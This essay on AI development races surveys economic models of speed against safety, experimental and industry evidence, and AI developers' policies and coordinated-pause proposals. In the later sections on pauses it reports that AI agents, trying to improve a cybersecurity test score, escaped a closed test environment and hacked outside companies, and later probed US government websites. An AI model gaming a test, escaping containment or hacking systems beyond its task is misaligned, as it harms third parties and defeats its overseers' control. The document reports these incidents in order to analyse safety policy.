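The older models of patent races are about effort, not safety. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) studies two competitors whose research may or may not succeed. In its main model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap shrinks. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race.

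A success is worth most when the competitors are level, because it takes one of them out of a close contest that demands a lot of effort and into a lead that takes less effort to defend. A follower far behind needs several successes to draw level, and then it still faces the close contest. In a laboratory version of such a race, Kassab and Xie (2025) found that people who were level made the most effort, leaders made less, and followers made the least.

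A lead can also end the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that even a tiny head start can sometimes make rivals give up. Suppose a patent takes ten equal steps and two companies can work equally fast. A company one step ahead can always stay ahead, so its rival has no reason to spend anything. The rival keeps going only if it could leapfrog the leader, for example through a single discovery worth several steps. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) likewise found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

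Followers in AI have overtaken leaders several times, so companies near the front have good reason to keep trying. The result that followers give up probably applies to companies much further back.

Effort also affects whether a gap lasts. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found that two firms tend to move towards whichever position gives them the larger combined payoff. If a clear leader and a weak follower earn more in total than two level rivals, this effect tends to widen the gap.

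In 2005 the economist Philippe Aghion and four colleagues reported an inverted U in the patents of British companies, with innovation rising as competition got tougher and then falling. They explained it with two opposite effects. When companies are level, tougher competition lowers the profit from staying level, so they innovate to get ahead. When one company is clearly ahead, tougher competition lowers the profit its follower would earn by catching up, so the follower tries less. In their model, most industries are level when competition is weak, and most have a clear leader when it is fierce. The inverted U therefore relates innovation to how tough competition is, not how close the competitors are. It may not be universal, since a 2013 study of American manufacturers by Aamir Hashmi found a slightly negative relation.

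A company can try harder to win a race without becoming less careful, because it could spend more on speed and safety at once. Close races endanger safety only if speed and safety require the same limited resources, such as time, chips or money.

### How a lead pays for precautions

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race among *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. They assume that taking more safety precautions slows a team down. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

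A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can finish first only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Undercutting the leader pays if

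$$s-\Delta > (1-e)\,s, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader therefore can't go above Δ/*e* without losing the race, and no safety level can exceed 1:

$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\left(\frac{\Delta}{e},\,1\right)$$

This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result. The average risk also matches their formula. If every capability between 0 and *µ* is equally likely, the best of *n* teams leads the next by *µ*/(*n* + 1) on average. When *µ* is no larger than *e*, the cap of 1 never applies, so the average chance of disaster should be 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

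With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team gets about 0.2 whether it wins with a safety level of just under 0.2 or concedes and gets half of 0.4. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.25, the formula gives 1.2, so the cap applies and the leader takes every precaution. The second team could win with a safety level just under 0.7, but it does better by conceding, which gives it a payoff of 0.75.

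These are the safest outcomes the model allows. A team that expects to lose the race is no worse off for being careless, and a careless follower forces the leader to be less careful too. In the first example, the leader's safety could therefore settle anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4.

The model measures a lead in units of the advantage a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. Suppose full precautions take six months and enmity is 1. A leader that is eleven and a half months ahead has time for all of them, but one that is three months ahead has time for only half. If full precautions take two months, both leaders have time for all of them, so convergence that cuts the lead from eleven and a half months to three makes no difference to safety.

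Enmity matters as much as the lead, and companies can lower it by sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by the winner to give part of its profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and the companies regard that donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, the paper's formula multiplies effective enmity by 0.625. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, this raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.64, although the lead hasn't changed.

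### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1. The range of capabilities, *µ*, measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners.

| Range of capabilities (*µ*) | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If all teams know all capabilities |
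|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's ability can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. If it lowers its safety slightly, it gains a small chance of overtaking another team but makes the outcome more dangerous if it wins. When ability varies a lot, the extra danger outweighs the gain, and every team takes full precautions.

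Teams that know only their own capability take risks if they are weak. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. But when teams know everyone's capability, even a strong leader takes risks if the second team is close behind, which is much more common.

More information sometimes lowers the risk. If enmity and *µ* are both 0.5, two teams have a 78% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and a 67% chance when all capabilities are public.

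When capabilities are public, adding teams always raises the risk because the average lead shrinks. With an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 4, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 23% to 45%. But a similar exception can occur when each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and the same *µ*, the same increase in teams lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

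None of these percentages is an estimate of real-world risk. The results also depend on each team choosing its safety level once, with no chance to respond to what the others do.

### Dividing resources among more developers

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of being first but leaves less for safety. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

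The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. With more firms than that, even the winner should expect to be worse off, but firms keep racing. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth −2 to every firm, and there is a 40% chance of disaster whoever wins. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and the loser's is −0.8. A firm with an even chance of winning expects −0.5 if it races and −0.8 if it drops out while its rival continues. Racing is therefore the better choice for each firm if its rival races, even though both would get 0 if neither did.

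More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer because firms spend some of them on precautions. A cap on computing power could therefore make development less safe in a market with few competitors.

These results concern the number of firms, which doesn't determine how close they are to each other. Even the effect of adding firms depends on how the model is set up. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless.

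### The contest for the prize and the shared hazard

A racing developer may hurry because it wants to beat its rivals, or because it ignores much of the danger its speed creates for them. Gan (2026) tries to separate these reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a different paper from the one about diffusion.

In one model, three equal developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses top human experts in every field. The longer the race lasts, the more safety research the developers can finish. A catastrophe at one developer destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, they compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08.

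Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard. If a rule binds every developer, they all wait, and one of them wins the prize whatever the date. The only cost of delay is then the discount rate *r*, the monthly loss from receiving income later. The developers as a group gain from waiting if *V* is at least *r*.

A developer that waits alone lowers the industry's hazard by only *V*/*N*, where *N* is the number of developers, because it controls only one of the *N* research programmes. It also loses ground in the contest. It therefore waits only if

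$$\frac{V}{N} \ge r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad V \ge Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here *κ* measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. When *N* is 3, *r* is 0.25%, *κ* is 7.5% and *π* is one half, another month is worthwhile under the common rule if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.25 points, 33 times as much.

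The table shows the results. All the figures come from Gan except the 37 months, which follows from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Racing, but each developer counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
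| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The difference in risk between racing and the common rule is 69 percentage points. Removing the contest closes 91% of this difference if it is done first, but only 39% if the developers already count all the hazard from their own research. The order matters because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to the danger, to every advantage of speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, so the result that the contest matters most depends on a high level of danger.

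The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets *κ* so that this is the equilibrium. The model is therefore not evidence that real developers race this fast. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* produces the assumed behaviour. The 69 months are an output of the scenario, and they require capability research to almost stop.

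Safety research is also fixed at 5% of computing power, so the developers compromise on safety by hurrying rather than by cutting the safety budget. Requiring every developer to spend 25% on safety research lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if the developers didn't respond by moving even more computing power from customers to capability research.

The developers in Gan's model are exactly level, so it doesn't directly show what happens when a gap closes. But the same contest formula works for two unequal developers. Arriving one month earlier raises a leader's chance of winning by about 1.5 percentage points if it is twelve months ahead and by 1.8 if it is three months ahead, so closeness hardly matters at this value of *κ*. If *κ* were 50% a month, so that small leads nearly decided the contest, the gain would be 0.1 points for a leader twelve months ahead and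 6.3 for one three months ahead. So convergence makes speed much more valuable only if the first to arrive takes most of the prize.

Restraint by one developer reduces the risk relatively little. If only one of the three adopts the research share set by the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because, in their model, a convincing commitment by one firm makes its competitors slow down.

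In Gan's model, immediately sharing every capability finding removes the race, because all the developers work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Each developer's research also changes the danger and the arrival date for everyone in the same proportion, so each developer makes the same trade-off between them as under a common rule. On average, developers use only 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, the same as under the common rule.

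Real sharing is never this complete. A developer that delays publishing its findings has a head start until it publishes, and secret research brings back part of the contest. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, which could use the published findings without joining the arrangement.

### When tied developers can pause together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change speed at any time, between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (racing). Safety research raises the level of capability that people can handle safely, at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. Once the more advanced firm passes that level, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good.

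A firm's profit grows at a rate of *α* times its own speed minus *β* times its rival's, where *α* is larger than *β*. Fudenberg and Koh examine a strategy in which a follower races until it catches up. The leader may also race for a while, or it may pause and let the follower draw level. Once tied, the firms pause until safety catches up and then advance together at speed *g*. But if they are too far above the threshold, they race because waiting would take too long.

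Whether this kind of pacing is an equilibrium depends on the hazard *λ*, the rate at which disaster strikes above the threshold (or, if the rate rises with distance, an equivalent constant rate):

$$\text{pacing possible: } \lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta), \qquad \text{racing possible: } \lambda \le (1-g)\,\alpha$$

If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe speed, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the hazard is lower than this gain, racing forever is worth more than pacing, and no agreement to pace can last. For a single firm, racing adds (1 − *g*)*α* to profit growth. When the hazard is higher than (1 − *g*)*α*, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never stops, so a permanent race can't be an equilibrium.

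Between these limits, both racing and pacing are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold. If the leader expects the follower to join it in pacing, it slows down and lets the follower catch up. If it expects the follower to race forever, it races, even though the gap and the danger are the same, because racing would earn it 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3396 for slowing down.

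Fudenberg and Koh's model qualifies what Armstrong and colleagues found about closeness. In Armstrong's model, a tie is the worst position because a team with no lead can't take precautions without falling behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a tie is what lets both firms hold back without either losing ground. The main difference is that Armstrong's teams choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival that breaks the pause by speeding up themselves. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggested that agreements might let teams escape the race to the bottom.

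A firm can respond to its rival only if it knows what the rival is doing. In another version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival releases an AI model. A firm can therefore speed up secretly and build a lead before its rival notices. The table shows how long the lag can be before pacing breaks down. It applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to a constant hazard, using parameter values from one of their illustrations (*α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3).

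| Hazard above the safety threshold | Equilibria when firms see each other's progress at once | Longest hidden period at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing | None |
| 0.7 | Racing or pacing | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Pacing | Any length |

These numbers show a pattern and are not forecasts. If the unit of time were a year, a discount rate of 3 would mean firms value next year's profit at only 5% of this year's.

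Hidden progress is a real problem. Anthropic, for example, had internal access to Mythos Preview for months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could track developers' internal progress, which would shorten the hidden period and make pacing easier to sustain.

The two models deal with different kinds of information, so this result need not contradict the finding that information raises the risk. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are before making their only choice, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn whether a rival has sped up and can respond. In practice, one disclosure may provide both kinds of information. A report on a developer's unreleased models could show rivals that the developer is dangerously close and also confirm that it is keeping to a pause.

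In *Racing to Ruin*, which presents an earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that transparency can hurt even when it concerns what rivals are doing. In their model, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops. If firms learn of a stop slowly, an endless race can be an equilibrium, because a rival would notice the stop too late to follow. When firms learn of a stop faster, each loses less by waiting until the other has stopped. At middling levels of trust, both may then wait for the other to go first. Initial improvements in monitoring can therefore prevent an early stop, which becomes possible again only once detection is very fast. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

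### Whether a bigger catastrophe deters anyone

Fudenberg and Koh's models imply that a high enough hazard makes firms stop. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) instead concludes that if a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, making it more severe doesn't slow the race.

The earlier example with two firms shows why. Winning was worth −0.2 and losing −0.8, a difference of 0.6. If the harm from a disaster were 20 instead of 2, winning would be worth −7.4 and losing −8, and the difference would still be 0.6. The harm cancels out because the firm faces it whether it wins or loses. Tan argues that a larger catastrophe only increases the number of situations in which competitors go ahead against their own interest. Tan's proposed remedies change the difference between winning and losing, by making the company that causes harm pay for it or by sharing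 the prize.

The cancellation depends on the risk staying the same if one competitor holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a pause can lower the risk because the rival sees it and may pause too. In the example, a firm that expects its rival to continue races, because racing gives it −0.5 and stopping gives it −0.8. If it expects its rival to stop when it does, it stops, because stopping then gives it 0.

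In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries that each choose to race or pause. The model includes both the size of the gap between them and how bad a catastrophe would be. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on expert surveys, and that pausing removes that risk. If the countries are nearly level and consider a catastrophe only moderately bad, racing is the only stable outcome. If they consider it worse, both racing and a joint pause are stable, and whether they pause depends on trust. If they consider it worse still, each prefers to pause whatever the other does.

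A wide gap creates its own danger in this model. A leader confident of winning may pause out of caution, while the follower sees a chance to overtake and races.

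## What people and companies do in close races

In the race models, how a close race affects safety depends largely on whether competitors can see and respond to each other's moves. A laboratory game, a study of biologists racing to publish, and research on airlines give some idea of how people actually behave. The evidence on AI developers consists of published policies, press reports, and the pauses and proposals of 2026.

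### A race between paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, put them in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose either "safe", which moved them forward one step, or "unsafe", which moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever had gone furthest at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Each round also paid a small amount:

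| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk depended on how often they had chosen unsafe:

$$\text{risk of setback} = p_{max} \times \frac{\text{unsafe rounds}}{\text{all rounds}}$$

The maximum, *p*<sub>max</sub>, was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

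These rules make it very tempting to choose unsafe once. If both players choose safe for nine rounds, they tie and get 59 units each. If one of them chooses unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of losing it even when the maximum risk is 90%, and can expect about 99 units. But if both choose unsafe every time, each can expect only about 7 units.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, and 64% of the time in a 10% group that they added later.

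They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices that 338 participants had made from the second round on. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. In a simple regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice (a coefficient of 0.86), which would raise the probability from 50% to 70% for a player who otherwise chose unsafe half the time. In the most detailed regression, the coefficient was 0.61, which would raise it to 65%.

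The evidence on race position is weaker. The most detailed regression gives a coefficient of −0.30 for each step of lead, enough to lower a 50% chance of choosing unsafe to 43%. That result only just reaches statistical significance, and it applies only when both players chose safe in the previous round. Adding up the regression's terms gives the effect in the other cases:

| Previous round | Effect of one more step of lead on the log-odds of choosing unsafe |
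|---|---|
| Both chose safe | −0.3 |
| Only the rival chose unsafe | −0.1 |
| Only the player chose unsafe | +0.2 |
| Both chose unsafe | +0.2 |

Leaders therefore seem to have become more cautious mainly in pairs that were already playing safely. In the simple regression, which averages over all four cases, leaders were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option.

This is hard to interpret because of how players got ahead. Everyone moved at least one step a round, and each unsafe choice added half a step, so the leaders were always the players who had chosen unsafe more often than their rivals. An experimenter would have to assign head starts at random to separate the effect of leading from the character of the people who lead.

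The experiment has other limits. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after seeing the data. In the type of regression they had planned, the effects of the rival's choice and of the lead both narrowly missed significance. Even the most detailed regression explained little of the variation in choices. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment didn't test what people would do without one. The stakes were only a few pounds. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster at an AI developer could hurt everyone.

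The tendency to copy a rival matters more for AI than the finding about leads. It resembles Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that each firm's restraint depends on the other's. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated players who gradually adopt whichever of four simple strategies earns most. When selection for earnings was strong, the winning strategy at a maximum risk of 10% was to choose the unsafe option every time. At 60% it was to start with the unsafe option and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start with the safe option and then copy. The real participants behaved much more randomly than the simulated players.

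### Biologists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this competition to study whether racing lowers the quality of work. Their data come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when a team collected its measurements, when it submitted the finished structure, and how well the structure fits the measurements. That fit is an objective measure of quality, which is rare in research.

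Hill and Stein counted a structure as part of a race if another team was working on the same or a very similar protein at the same time. But scientists usually can't see each other's progress, so the fear of a rival affects their work whether or not one exists. Hill and Stein therefore also estimated how attractive each protein was before anyone had solved it. They used facts scientists already knew, such as the organism it came from and how many papers had discussed it, to predict how many citations it would bring.

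They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this measure with proteins at the 10th. The more attractive proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race (roughly 10% were, compared with 6%). Scientists finished work on them two and a half months sooner, when a project typically took 1.8 years, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might be harder to solve. To test this, Hill and Stein used 4,219 structures from publicly funded groups whose mission was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had less reason to care about being first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, their work on important proteins should have suffered as much as other scientists' work did.

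| Change from the least to the most attractive proteins | Other scientists | Publicly funded groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality (standard deviations) | 0.7 lower | 0.3 lower | 0.4 |

On the least attractive proteins, the two groups did about equally good work. Hill and Stein attribute the difference of 0.4 standard deviations to competition and consider it a conservative estimate, because the publicly funded groups may have cared somewhat about being first too.

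The comparison is imperfect because those groups worked on smaller proteins and often didn't write a paper at all, but other checks support it. Adjusting for protein size reduced the overall drop in quality by only about a tenth, and senior scientists did worse work on attractive proteins than on their other proteins. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein also randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed they had strong competition worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

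This supports the claim that competition makes professionals hurry better than the laboratory game does, but it concerns how likely it is that a rival exists, not how far behind the rival is. AI developers know more about their competitors than biologists know about theirs, because they can test released models, but they know much less about unreleased ones.

Mistakes in this field can also be fixed. Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, usually by repeating the experiment at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at $2.3 to $6.6 billion since 1971. If a rushed AI model caused a catastrophe, repeating the experiment would not undo the damage.

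### Financial pressure on airlines

Airline accidents have long been recorded, so researchers can compare airlines' safety with their finances. In a 1990 paper, *Profitability and Product Quality*, the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and incidents, and the relationship was strongest among the smaller ones.

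Low profit is only a rough measure of how close a race is, since an airline can lose money because of fuel prices or a recession. Boeing's 737 MAX is a more direct example of rivalry. In 2020 the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect the MAX's schedule. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. However, investigators examined this programme so closely because it ended in disaster, and we can't infer from it how often close competitors build aircraft safely.

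### What AI developers' policies say about rivals

In January 2025, a few days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is unusually direct evidence that a rival's progress changed a developer's schedule, though he didn't say whether OpenAI would shorten its safety tests.

Three months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months, while some testers of o3 expected less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

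Both accounts could be true, because calendar time is a poor measure of care. A team with good automated tests may learn more in a week than an earlier team did in a month. The change in the time between the end of training and release is less alarming. According to Cloutier and colleagues, it roughly halved between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, though this compares single models from two companies.

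Written policies are firmer evidence than anonymous sources. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards its most capable models need. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

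Convergence affects how soon OpenAI could use the clause, even though the clause contains nothing about the size of the company's lead. Suppose OpenAI is the first to build a dangerous capability, and a careless rival follows. OpenAI would have to keep its full safeguards for at least a year if the rival is a year behind, but it could start to consider weaker ones after three months if the rival is only three months behind.

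Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once promised that the company would pause training if it couldn't make a more capable model safe enough. But the 2024 version already had an exception under which Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk.

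The February 2026 revision went further and dropped the promise to pause alone. Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Time, Anthropic now promises to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leadership thinks both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

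Convergence makes that last condition hard to apply. By late 2026, different companies led different rankings. If several companies can each reasonably say that another is ahead, none of them may accept a duty that applies only to the leader.

These policies show that developers consider competitors when deciding how much safety to require, but not how much safety work a company gave up because a particular gap narrowed.

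### What developers spend on safety

Little is public about how AI developers behave in close races. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team, and Fortune reported that the team had never received its promised share.

A close race doesn't explain this well, because no other company had matched GPT-4 for most of the team's existence. A developer with a long lead can also underfund safety, perhaps because customers and product teams want the same chips.

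More money may have gone to safety since then. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI moved resources towards safety after one of its unreleased models escaped from its test environment in 2026. But a one-off shift is hard to compare with a share of computing power promised three years earlier. Without yearly figures, outsiders can't tell whether spending on safety has kept pace with spending on capability.

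### Pauses and restricted releases

Close competition doesn't always prevent restraint, as OpenAI showed when it paused training in 2026. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents, while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the AI start-up Hugging Face. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

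It is unclear how much OpenAI stopped, or for how long. Heath described the pause as still under way in mid-August, and *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing releases as well as development. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that the pause had covered only parts of the company's frontier work.

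OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about six weeks after disclosing the breach. If scaling01 was right that GPT-6 had finished training by July, the pause delayed OpenAI's work on later models but may not have delayed this release.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on several US government websites during the summer. Within hours, it again paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. OpenAI published no criteria for that confidence, so the decision to resume remained its own.

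Both pauses followed embarrassing incidents. They are evidence that a developer with rivals close behind will stop for a while when the danger becomes public. They are weaker evidence of whether it would stop for a danger that only its own staff had noticed.

OpenAI had another reason to save computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop taking new subscribers for its $200-a-month plan. Siddiqui also cited a Bloomberg report that Altman had told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with competitors. A company short of chips loses less by pausing than one with idle chips, since it can use the freed chips to serve customers. This makes the pause a weaker test of how much OpenAI would sacrifice for safety, though its safety concerns may still be sincere.

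Only some restricted releases are evidence of voluntary restraint. Anthropic chose to give Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. But it suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials judged it similarly capable. A count of delayed releases is a fair measure of developers' caution only if it excludes delays that the government imposed.

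### Calls for everyone to slow down

Developers have been more willing to call for joint restraint than to promise to hold back on their own. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

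The statement calls for the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It doesn't commit signatories to anything or call for any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. According to the statement, "intense competitive pressure" prevents any developer from slowing down alone. This is useful testimony from people inside the companies, but it also gives them an excuse for not slowing down.

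In September, OpenAI's Pachocki went further than the statement, writing that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The same week, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing both companies of racing irresponsibly towards self-improving AI. Condon reported that the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown by the end of the month.

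The American government didn't want a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but told reporters that the country wouldn't be "putting on brakes". Sharing information doesn't limit what either side may build, but it could still help by making each side's progress easier to see.

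In November the companies' proposals became more specific. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Pachocki had proposed shared limits, with perplexity as a common metric. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the thresholds could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and his co-author Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

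That promise is hard to enforce because nobody has defined when a developer would be breaking it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model, but that it hasn't specified the threshold or what a developer must do to pass. Until several companies agree on those details, the proposal doesn't oblige even OpenAI to stop at any particular level.

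A limit on pretraining loss alone would let developers continue to race on reinforcement learning, because pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from it. OpenAI suggests combining perplexity with other tests, which would make it harder to race this way.

### Whether shared limits protect the leaders

Critics have long suspected large AI companies of using safety concerns to keep out competitors. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some of them were encouraging fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI.

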